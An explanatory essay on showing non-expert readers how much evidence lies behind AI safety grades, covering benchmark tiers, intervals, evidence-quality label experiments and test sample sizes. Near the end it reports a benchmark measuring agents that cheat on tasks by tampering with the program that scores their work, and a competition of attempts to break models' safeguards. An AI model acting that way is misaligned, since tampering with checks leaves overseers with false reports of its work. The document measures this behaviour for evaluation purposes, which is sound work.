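# How to Show Non-Expert Readers the Evidence Behind AI Safety Grades

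## What AI safety grades are and what they leave out

An AI safety grade is a letter, tier or word, such as "C+" or "Very Good", that sums up test scores or expert judgements about the safety of an AI model or the company that makes it. Non-profits, industry associations and testing firms publish these grades, and most people who read them never see the tests. Two chatbots could both be graded "Good" after giving unsafe answers to 2 percent of harmful test requests, even if testers sent 100 requests to one and 10,000 to the other. The second grade would have a hundred times as much testing behind it, but readers couldn't tell from the label. Label designers have to decide how to show this difference to people without statistical training, so that they trust a grade about as far as its evidence warrants.

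### From test to grade

Most grades for AI models are produced by the same steps. Testers write prompts (requests to the model), collect the answers, decide which answers count as safety failures, compute a score, and use a set of cut-offs to convert the score into a word or letter. AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test) from the industry association MLCommons, is a useful example because its designers documented most of these steps.

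*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 English prompts for version 1.0, with 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. The prompts imitate naive users and users who know a few tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. They do not imitate an expert who adapts the attack to the model's replies, and each exchange ends after one answer. The final grade does not show readers any of these choices.

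A group of AI models, called judge models, then decides whether each of the tested model's answers counts as a failure, because having people read every answer would be slow and the results would be hard to repeat. Human raters check a small share. MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and as a result they wrongly flag a good many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider these mistakes the largest source of error they have observed, and the mistakes are also no longer visible once the answers are reduced to a count.

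The safety score is the number of unsafe answers divided by the total number of answers. It doesn't show how large the test was, because 2 unsafe answers out of 100 and 200 out of 10,000 both give 2 percent.

AILuminate then divides that score by the score of a reference system, which represents the two best performers among small, openly available models. A model receives "Very Good" if its failure rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if it is above that but no more than one and a half times the reference rate, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" if it is any higher. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, 0.1 percent unsafe answers. "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the better small open models of the day, which is quite different from the word's ordinary meaning. A model that fails at 0.6 times the reference rate also gets the same grade as one that fails at 1.4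 times.

The two chatbots from the beginning show how much information a grade can leave out. This example ignores judging mistakes and assumes that the reference system fails on exactly 2 percent of prompts. The table gives a 95% interval for each chatbot, calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard one for percentages. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

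| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe answers | 2 | 200 |
| Score | 2% | 2% |
| Grade | Good | Good |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 0.6% to 7.0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Grades that fit the interval | Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor | Good |

So for the first chatbot, the test has ruled out the top tier and almost nothing else. AILuminate's real test uses far more than 100 prompts, but more prompts do not remove errors in judging, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a result can span several grades. (The same judges also score the reference system, which cancels part of the error.) MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists the main limits in plain words, including a warning that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. A journalist or a salesperson can still quote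 the grade without mentioning these limits.

Some scorers assess company documents instead of prompting models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies that AI companies publish against a checklist, with marks such as 25 percent for "partially addressed" and 50 percent for "moderately addressed". The marks show whether a company has committed to a process, regardless of how good that process is. A company can get credit for defining the capability level at which it would treat a model as dangerous, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The study includes the quotations and reasoning behind every mark, so a patient reader can check the marks, which isn't possible from the total alone.

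### The kinds of grade and the people who use them

AILuminate's five words are tiers computed from test results. A composite index combines several tests into one number. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, introduced an index built from five evaluations. Other publishers report a separate failure rate for each hazard, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does for each model. Letter grades can also come from a panel of experts who review evidence about a company. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Ratings for families are similar to these panel grades. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, has human testers stress-test products that children use and publishes verdicts such as "Moderate risk" and "Unacceptable Risk".

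Many graders also draw on model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits. Developers often call the long versions system cards. Graders use these cards as evidence. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave its panel evidence from model cards along with research papers, benchmark results and a company survey. In letters covered by Alabama Political Reporter (December 2025), four US senators called the cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison is somewhat generous. A shopper can read a nutrition label in seconds because every manufacturer fills in the same lines, and an empty line would stand out. But according to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), existing technical reports in AI present scores "without surfacing what is missing". That project's remedy includes counting the documentation fields that a benchmark's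 publisher has left blank, and it deliberately assigns no letter grades.

Readers of this material have different decisions to make. Parents want to know whether a child should use a product. Buyers and managers often face a yes-or-no choice, and Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's single top-level grade for nontechnical people deciding whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. Journalists decide what to tell the public. Gray Swan offers them press kits with summaries and charts, and the Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured its previous edition. Legislators use the same material to judge whether companies disclose enough. In the text that Senator Britt's office released, the senators argued that disclosure helps outside evaluators assess a model's risks and helps consumers and governments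 make better-informed decisions.

A one-word grade can help non-expert readers, but it leaves out how much evidence there is behind it. A purchasing manager with an afternoon to choose between eight chatbots will not read eight system cards, and a grade that reflects real testing is better than a guess from the brand name. But readers can nearly always find out more before deciding yes or no, by asking the vendor for further tests or starting with a small trial. To judge whether that is worth doing, they need to know how much evidence there is already.

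### Evidential weight

The idea that the amount of evidence should have its own measure is a century old. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A new piece of relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but on Keynes's account it always increases the weight.

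Keynes illustrated the point with an urn of black and white balls. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half if someone knows that half the balls are white. It is also one half if they know nothing about the proportions and have no reason to expect one colour more than the other, but it then rests on far less knowledge. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, retells an older example from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that is closer to AI testing. A person draws from a bag of red and black beans in unknown proportion and finds that half of the beans drawn are red. The best estimate for the whole bag is one half whether they drew 2 beans or 1,000, but only the larger sample justifies much confidence in it.

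The evidential weight of a safety grade is the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Weight doesn't depend on whether the grade is good or bad, so a "Poor" can have much more weight than an "Excellent". If testers gave the first chatbot another 9,900 prompts and it again failed on 2 percent of them, its score and grade would stay the same, but both would have much more weight.

Keynes was less sure than later admirers have been about how important the idea was. He thought people can compare two weights only in limited cases, most clearly when one body of evidence contains the other and adds to it. This makes it hard to print weight on a label. Ten thousand prompts of one kind outweigh the first hundred of them, but Keynes gives no formula for deciding whether they also outweigh three weeks of work by a few skilled attackers, so that remains a matter of judgement.

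Philosophers also disagree about whether new evidence always adds weight. Peden sides with those who doubt it, including Jochen Runde, who pointed out that new evidence can show the existing evidence to be more limited than anyone had thought. For example, a grader might learn that a test's prompts had leaked into a model's training data, so the model may have memorized safe replies to them. That information is new and relevant, but it makes the model's high score much weaker evidence of its safety. It seems sensible to agree with Peden that a later discovery can reduce weight. A label would then need updating when someone finds a flaw in a test, even if no one has run the test again.

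Keynes did see one practical use for weight. He thought that when we know little but could learn more, it is often best to learn more before acting, which is the purchasing manager's third option. He could find no principle for deciding how much more to learn.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

The width of an interval is an unreliable measure of the weight of evidence. More prompts usually narrow the interval, but Keynes warned that more evidence reduces the spread only in some cases. It can also eliminate the middle values and leave the extremes, which widens the spread. In AI testing, the greater danger is a very narrow interval around a number that comes from a poor test.

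van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, supply the vocabulary for this. Direct uncertainty is uncertainty about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and a communicator can often express it as a range or a probability. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the knowledge underneath, and usually takes the form of a list of caveats or a rating on an ordered scale. Their example is a criminal trial. A forensic expert testifies that a DNA profile would match a random person once in 10 million. That figure expresses direct uncertainty. The doubts that a defence lawyer raises about the size of the DNA database, or about contamination of the sample, are indirect, and they bear on whether the court should believe the figure of 10 million at all.

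For the first chatbot, the interval from 0.6 to 7.0 percent expresses direct uncertainty. Suppose nobody has compared its judge model's decisions with those of human experts. This adds indirect uncertainty, which the interval does not include. If the judge misses half of all unsafe answers, the true failure rate is about twice the reported one, and testing another million prompts would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

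Readers can also easily mistake a label for the strength of the evidence as a label for the size of the danger. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "Carcinogenic to humans", because it finds the evidence of a link with cancer equally convincing for both. The category does not show how much cancer either one causes, and van der Bles and colleagues report that this has led to considerable public confusion. A label that marks strong evidence of a small danger could mislead readers in the same way.

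Much of what safety grades leave out comes from three weaknesses in the tests: small samples, saturation and coverage gaps. A sample is too small when it has too few prompts to estimate a failure rate precisely, like the 100 prompts for the first chatbot. A test is saturated when so many systems score near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A coverage gap is a harm, language, user group or condition of use that the tests did not include, such as long conversations in AILuminate 1.0. An interval can show the uncertainty from a small sample, but saturation and coverage gaps need to be described in words or given a separate rating.

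### Over-trust and undue distrust

Over-trust means relying on a grade more than its evidence justifies. It can do great harm when someone removes analysts' caveats before the public sees their findings. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an extreme case from outside AI, the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, which omitted or blurred expressions of uncertainty from the original intelligence assessments. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction, and the official review called the weakened caveats a serious failing but found no deliberate distortion.

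Undue distrust, the opposite error, means discounting a grade more than the limits of its evidence justify. Critics of AI testing can make this error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the main criticisms of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are close to worthless, and calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 roughly independent prompts, the odds that it fails once in 200 prompts rather than once in 100 rise by a factor of nearly 14, so a reader who dismisses the result ignores substantial evidence. For a rarer harm, the odds that the model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000 rise by a factor of only about 1.3, so the result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

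## What readers assume when the evidence is not described

The most direct experiments suggest that readers assume a claim is fairly well supported unless someone tells them otherwise, though these experiments were about health information during the COVID-19 pandemic, not AI. A safety grade with weak evidence therefore probably gets more trust when its publisher doesn't mention the weakness.

### Experiments with evidence labels

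Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, reported two randomized online experiments with 2,140 adults in the United States. Participants saw a version of an infographic from *The Lancet* that gave the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 as 16 percent without eye protection and 5.5 percent with it. Everyone saw the same numbers, and the main difference between versions was a line about the evidence. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how trustworthy the information was, how effective eye protection was, and how likely they were to wear it in busy public places.

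In the first experiment, 949 people saw a line that rated the evidence as either "low" or "high". Average trust was 4.11 with "low" and 4.74 with "high". This gap is 0.39 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "high" version would report more trust than a random reader of the "low" version about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. The label also affected how effective people thought eye protection was (d = 0.27) and whether they intended to wear it (d = 0.18). Readers who were good with numbers reacted more strongly to the label. Half the participants read "certainty of evidence" instead of "quality of evidence", which made no difference to trust, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

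The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version that did not mention the quality of the evidence. Average trust was 4.07 with the "low" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.68 with the "high" label. People trusted the information more with no label than with "low" (d = 0.25), but the gap between no label and "high" was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of effectiveness followed the same pattern. Intentions to wear eye protection did not differ reliably this time.

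Schneider and colleagues concluded that people who saw no quality label responded as if the evidence were of high quality. This slightly overstates their results, because failing to detect a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are the same. As an alternative, the researchers suggest that people may assume undescribed evidence is of middling quality, and then react more strongly to bad news about it than to good news. Under either explanation, people trust a claim with weak evidence more when it has no label than when it has an accurate one.

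*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which the same group tested more kinds of label on 6,489 people in Britain between April and July 2020. Participants read one sentence giving the share of people with a positive COVID-19 test who would die (8 in 100 in the April version). Some then read a second sentence about the quality of the evidence. All of them rated how much they trusted the figure and how far they and the government should base decisions on it. The table compares each label with no label, using Cohen's d. A minus sign means less trust or use, and an asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

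| Study | Description of the evidence | Trust | Use in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Uncertain, because experts disagree | −0.24* | −0.20* |
| April | Uncertain, because data are lacking | −0.28* | −0.19* |
| May | Uncertain, could be high or low | −0.36* | −0.33* |
| May | Fairly certain, because experts agree | +0.24* | 0.04 |
| May | Fairly certain, because there is a lot of data | +0.13 | less than 0.01 |
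| July | Low | −0.31* | −0.28* |
| July | Low, because experts disagree | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| July | Low, because data are lacking | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| July | Uncertain, could be high or low | −0.22 | −0.29* |
| July | High | +0.16 | 0 |
| July | High, because experts agree | +0.18 | 0.03 |

Labels that cast doubt on the evidence usually reduced both trust and use. Favourable labels had little effect on use but may raise trust slightly. Trust was slightly higher with a favourable label than with no label in all five comparisons (one American, four British), though only one difference was clearly more than chance. In both the American experiment and the July study, trust without a label was about two-thirds of the way from the level in the "low" group to the level in the "high" group. Readers therefore seem to place undescribed evidence nearer to "high" than to "low".

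Readers trusted evidence whose quality "could be high or could be low" about as little as evidence described as poor, even though the uncertain evidence might turn out to be excellent. A grader who admits that nobody has checked the judge model's decisions could expect a similar reaction.

Giving reasons made no clear difference either. In July, the three "low" groups did not differ reliably from one another, although only the label without an explanation reliably reduced trust compared with no label. Each group had only about 300 people, so the study cannot show whether an explanation slightly reduces the loss of trust. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a word as blunt as "low" may overshadow any explanation that follows, or that readers of an abstract statistic had little interest in the reasons. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might care more about them.

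These results all come from survey answers, which limits what they can show about over-trust. No score on a seven-point trust scale is the correct one, so the studies can't show whether people without a label trusted the figure too much or people who saw "low" trusted it too little. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to choose between products with known failure rates. The surveys also measured intentions, which people often don't carry out, and didn't establish what readers think "low" quality means. The British studies named no source for the figure, whereas AI grades usually come with a publisher's name. Readers who know that a company graded its own product may already be warier.

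### Strength and weight in human judgement

Telling readers how much evidence there is may not be enough, because research on judgement suggests that people often don't use this information well. In a 1992 study, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which includes how much of it there is and how credible its source is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is the strength, and the credibility of the writer is part of the weight. They argued that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

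*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force's research office, includes an early manuscript of the study. In one problem, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, but they did not know which side. They read the results of 12 sets of spins and estimated, for each set, the probability that the coin favoured heads. The most accurate student would win $20.

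The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. A coin that favours heads comes up heads 60 percent of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 40 percent of the time. Each head therefore multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Five heads in a row raise the odds from even to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent. If the coin gives 19 heads and 14 tails, the tails cancel 14 of the heads, and the remaining five again give 88 percent. Four of the 12 sets had this correct answer.

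| Spins | Heads | Share of heads | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 17 | 11 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 33 | 19 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' answers follow the share of heads closely, almost as if they had ignored the number of spins. Tversky and Griffin calculated that, across all 12 sets, strength had nearly six times as much influence on the answers as sample size, when the two should have had equal influence.

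This was a small study of an artificial task, but the explanation also reconciles two older findings that seemed to conflict. Ward Edwards found in the 1960s that people learn too little from large samples, while Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1971 that people, including researchers with statistical training, conclude too much from small ones. Edwards had mostly used large samples with moderate results, and Tversky and Kahneman had studied fairly strong results from small samples, so a reader who looks mainly at the result will make both errors.

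For a safety grade, the score is the strength of the evidence and the number of prompts is part of its weight. Readers may be more impressed by a chatbot that gave no unsafe answers to 50 prompts than by one that gave 10 unsafe answers to 10,000, although the larger test is far better evidence of a low failure rate. The same habit can lead readers to trust a spectacular result from a small test too much and a moderate result from a large test too little. The students made these errors even when they were shown the number of spins, so printing the number of prompts beside a grade may not be enough.

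Online shopping gives a more familiar test, because shops usually show the average star rating next to the number of reviews. In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein found that shoppers relied heavily on the average and gave too little weight to the number of reviews behind it. This fits Griffin and Tversky's account. But in *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), Derek Powell and colleagues found the opposite error. When two products have equally poor averages, the one with more reviews is more certain to be poor, yet people tended to prefer it. They seem to have taken a large number of reviews as a sign that the product was popular and therefore good.

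Readers can ignore a count or mistake it for praise. If they also mistake it for praise in AI grades, "Poor, based on 12,000 prompts" could make a chatbot look better than "Poor" alone. A count probably needs a short explanation, for example that the testers are fairly sure the product performs badly.

### Why readers don't see silence as a warning

A suspicious reader could learn something from a publisher's silence. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that this kind of suspicion should make silence impossible to sustain. Suppose publishers' evidence ranks from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), with each rank equally common, and publishers can reveal their rank or stay silent but can't lie. If everyone stays silent, readers assume the average, 3, so publishers ranked 4 and 5 gain by revealing their rank. The silent publishers are then ranked 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those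 ranked 3 gain by revealing theirs too. The average among silent publishers falls to 1.5, so those ranked 2 also reveal theirs. Only publishers ranked 1 have no reason to, so readers know that a silent publisher has the weakest evidence.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning in laboratory experiments. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when they received nothing. Senders withheld information largely because they expected receivers to react this way, and their expectations were accurate on average.

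Receivers kept trusting too much unless they got repeated feedback, and most readers of AI grades get very little of it. Someone who picks a chatbot because of a "Good" grade will probably never learn how thorough the tests were, and a rare failure may not appear in months of normal use.

The receivers in these experiments were playing a game about disclosure, so they had a reason to wonder what the sender was hiding, but readers of an ordinary label may never think about the quality of the evidence. Schneider and colleagues cite older psychological research suggesting that people automatically believe what they understand and doubt it only later, if something prompts them to. An unlabelled figure gives them no such prompt, whereas any mention of quality, even "could be high or could be low", raises the possibility that the figure is unreliable. Similarly, many people seem to assume that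 a regulator's approval of a drug is a sign of strong evidence.

### The cost of admitting weak evidence

These findings suggest that publishers of grades may lose trust by admitting that their evidence is weak. Suppose two publishers grade chatbots on equally weak evidence, and only one of them prints "quality of evidence: low". If readers react as they did in the American experiment, that publisher loses about 0.4 points of trust on the seven-point scale, while the other loses nothing. A publisher with strong evidence would gain perhaps 0.2 points by saying so, which may be too little to justify the effort of documenting it. The economists' argument depends on publishers with strong evidence disclosing it, so that readers think worse of those who stay silent, but the reward for disclosing it seems small.

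The lost trust doesn't seem to be a harm in itself, because readers ought to trust a grade less when the evidence is weak, and a publisher that stays silent about weak evidence receives trust it hasn't earned. But nobody knows whether "low" reduces trust by the right amount or by too much, and a candid publisher can still lose readers to a competitor.

Whether to disclose the quality of the evidence also depends on the purpose of the communication. Schneider and colleagues consider disclosure vital when someone is making an individual medical decision. They acknowledge that public health officials who want to persuade people to take a cheap precaution could be tempted to leave this information out, but warn that doing so may be unethical. Their later paper notes that officials might feel more justified in omitting it if the precaution can do little harm and the problem is a lack of data rather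 than disagreement among experts. A safety grade is closer to the medical case because it is meant to inform a choice, and relying on a mistaken grade could do much more damage than taking an unnecessary precaution such as wearing goggles.

Publishers could also admit that the evidence is weak and still give advice, as long as they explain why the advice makes sense. A grader might write that it has tried only 100 prompts on a chatbot, but that a short trial with adult staff carries little risk. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such an explanation could soften the effect of a "low" rating, though they did not test it. They also report that a numerical range around an estimate generally reduces trust much less than a "low" rating. But a range covers only direct uncertainty, so it can't replace the whole warning.

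Other writers argue that candour preserves trust in the long run, even if it lowers it at first. That may well be true, since a publisher that has admitted its doubts has less to explain when a grade turns out to be wrong. The experiments can't confirm it, because they measured each person's reaction only once.

Perhaps the most promising response is to change what readers expect. Schneider and colleagues point out that where evidence ratings are normal, people may see a missing rating as a warning sign and react to it much as they reacted to evidence of unknown quality. An article on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, a site where economists write for a wider audience, similarly urges policymakers to help customers understand "the sound of silence". AI grades could include a fixed line for the quality of the evidence, marked "not stated" wherever a publisher leaves it blank. But readers will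 only notice a missing rating once most grades carry one. Until then, the first publishers to include the line would lose trust to competitors that omit it, unless a regulator, an industry body or a large buyer required it from everyone.

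## Sample size: how many tests stand behind a score

The number of tests is the easiest part of the evidence's strength to report. It indicates how far chance alone might have moved a score. But the published count can overstate the evidence if many tests are nearly the same, and adding tests doesn't correct a judge model's mistakes.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 3 percent of the harmful requests in a test. Its true failure rate, the rate testers would find if they could try every request of the same kind, may be higher or lower. The table shows how much this uncertainty depends on the size of the test.

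| Prompts | Unsafe answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 2.7% to 3.4% |

These intervals come from the exact binomial method and are slightly wider than those from Wilson's formula. For the smallest test, the upper end is the failure rate at which only 2.5 percent of tests would produce 3 or fewer unsafe answers, and the lower end is the rate at which only 2.5 percent would produce 3 or more.

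Using more prompts reduces the chance error in a score, but testers need four times as many to halve it. The typical chance error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. At a 3 percent failure rate, this is 1.7 percentage points for 100 prompts, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.2 for 10,000.

Many textbooks turn this error into an interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 times its value. For 3 failures in 100 tests, that shortcut gives −0.3 to 6.3 percent, although a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures, it gives a range of zero width, as if the testers were certain. Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova warned against the shortcut in a 2025 position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the shortcut for large samples. A publisher with a small test can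 use the exact method or Wilson's formula instead.

Readers often want to know which of two products is safer, and separate intervals are a poor guide to that. For example, one chatbot might fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts and another on 30, giving overlapping intervals of 1.2 to 3.1 percent and 2.0 to 4.3 percent. If the testers used different prompts for each chatbot, the difference of one percentage point has an interval of about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so either chatbot could be safer. But if both chatbots answered the same prompts, and both failed on 18 of them, the comparison depends on the 2 prompts that only the first chatbot failed and the 12 that only the second failed. The interval for the difference is then about 0.3 to 1.7 points, which suggests that the first chatbot is safer.

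*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package for small AI evaluations. The paper recommends comparing systems in pairs on the same items, which cancels noise that both systems share, and publishing intervals for the differences. It also puts intervals and effect sizes ahead of significance tests. That seems right for safety grades, since a buyer needs to know how much safer one product might be than another.

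### When a test finds no failures

A score of zero is easy to misread as proof of safety. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate that such a result leaves open. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1−p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a chatbot really failed on 3 percent of requests, only about 1 in 20 tests of 100 prompts each would find no failures.

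| Tests without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

This bound is one-sided because we only need to know how high the rate could be. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval would be about 3.7/n. Both figures are upper limits rather than best guesses, and the true rate may be far lower.

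The last column applies to a million requests like those in the test, not a million ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, a million conversations contain about 1,000 of them. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures is then consistent with up to 3 failures per million conversations, compared with 3,000 per million requests like those in the test. A publisher that doesn't know how common harmful requests are can still give the figure per million harmful requests, but should say so.

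One failure in 1,000 tests, instead of none, raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.47 percent, which is less than readers might expect. A perfect score and a nearly perfect one therefore rule out similar failure rates.

MLCommons warns on one of its results pages that its tests have only "negative predictive power", and that a good performance means just that testers found no critical weaknesses. This is a sensible warning to buyers, but a large test with no failures is stronger evidence than the warning implies, as Kaur's calculation for 520 prompts showed.

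A failure rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) argues that even rigorous performance statistics are not enough to decide whether to deploy AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence), because they measure how often a model is right, not whether anyone could catch its errors. Three thousand failures per million could be tolerable if a person reviews each answer before acting on it, but unacceptable if an agent acts immediately.

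### Why the printed count can mislead

The calculations above assume that tests are independent, meaning that once the overall failure rate is known, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. Repeated runs of one scenario break this assumption. An agent that cheats once on a badly designed task will probably cheat on it again, so a second run adds less information than a new scenario would.

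Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs of each scenario, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those runs are. It is 0 when the runs are independent and 1 when every run of a scenario gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

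Suppose testers run 25 scenarios 40 times each and ρ is 0.3. They have 1,000 runs, but the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the runs give about as much information as 79 independent tests. For a score of 3 percent, the interval widens from 2.0–4.3 percent to roughly 0.9–9.5 percent.

| Design (illustrative, ρ = 0.3) | Total runs | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 125 | 57 |
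| 25 scenarios, 40 runs each | 1,000 | 79 |
| 25 scenarios, unlimited runs | unlimited | 83 |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Eight times as many runs raise the equivalent number only from 57 to 79, and more runs can never raise it above 83. Testers who want to predict behaviour in new situations should usually spend their money on more scenarios rather than more runs.

Testers can't estimate ρ when no run has failed, so a cautious publisher would count only the scenarios in that case. Under the exact version of the rule of three, 25 scenarios without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11 percent, while a reader who counted 1,000 runs would calculate an upper limit of 0.3 percent.

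Repeated runs are still useful for measuring behaviour in the chosen scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that many publishers treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of items the test is meant to represent. Forty runs per scenario can measure benchmark accuracy precisely and still leave generalized accuracy very uncertain. The report recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item and show how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty.

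Such models can also work with few repeats. In one example from *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), estimates from 5 trials per task were close to the results from 80. That is encouraging for testers with small budgets, but no model can provide information about kinds of task they never tried.

Near-copies of prompts cause the same problem as repeated runs. A tester can turn 100 requests into 1,000 by rewording each one ten ways. With ρ again at 0.3, those 1,000 prompts would count as about 270 independent ones. Ghosh and colleagues list this practice, which they call "prompt bulking", among the ways benchmarks can fail. One remedy they list is to report the number of original prompts and templates as the sample size. Their own suppliers were allowed to write some AILuminate prompts as variants of a new "seed" prompt, provided the variants were not essentially the same, so its 12,000 prompts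 may count as somewhat fewer independent tests.

There is no settled practice for reporting sample size. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance whose comment period closed in March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A label that gives both the number of scenarios and the number of runs would at least let an expert notice when a score rests on too few tests.

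### What Gray Swan's percentages are based on

One benchmark in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent. The tracker's home page gives these percentages without intervals.

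Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and that the confidence intervals are wide. The article gives one for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. It doesn't state the confidence level, but if it is 95 percent, about 140 independent runs would give an interval this wide.

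That is enough evidence for some claims but not others. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap between that score and 4.1 percent. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon is much less certain, because Neon's 8.0 percent is just above the top of the range for Opus 5.5 and is itself uncertain. Since the benchmark tests the models on the same scenarios, an interval for the difference between the two would be more useful than a separate range for each.

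An average can also hide where the failures occurred. A score near 4 percent could come from an agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or from one that cheats in about 1 run in 25 in every scenario. A buyer could avoid using the first agent in the situation where it cheats, but the second agent might cheat in any of them. With only 25 scenarios, adding or removing one bad scenario could move the score by about 4 percentage points.

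Readers can easily lose track of what the percentage measures. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8 percent of scenarios, but there were 25 scenarios, and 0.8 percent of 25 is a fifth of one scenario. The figure is an average share of runs, and it would be more accurate to label it that way.

Scores based on very large numbers of tests need the same care. For its competition of November 16 to 27, 2026, Gray Swan reports 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be only about a hundredth of a percentage point either way. But they came from 4,508 people, only 1,179 of whom ever succeeded, so the result depends a good deal on who took part.

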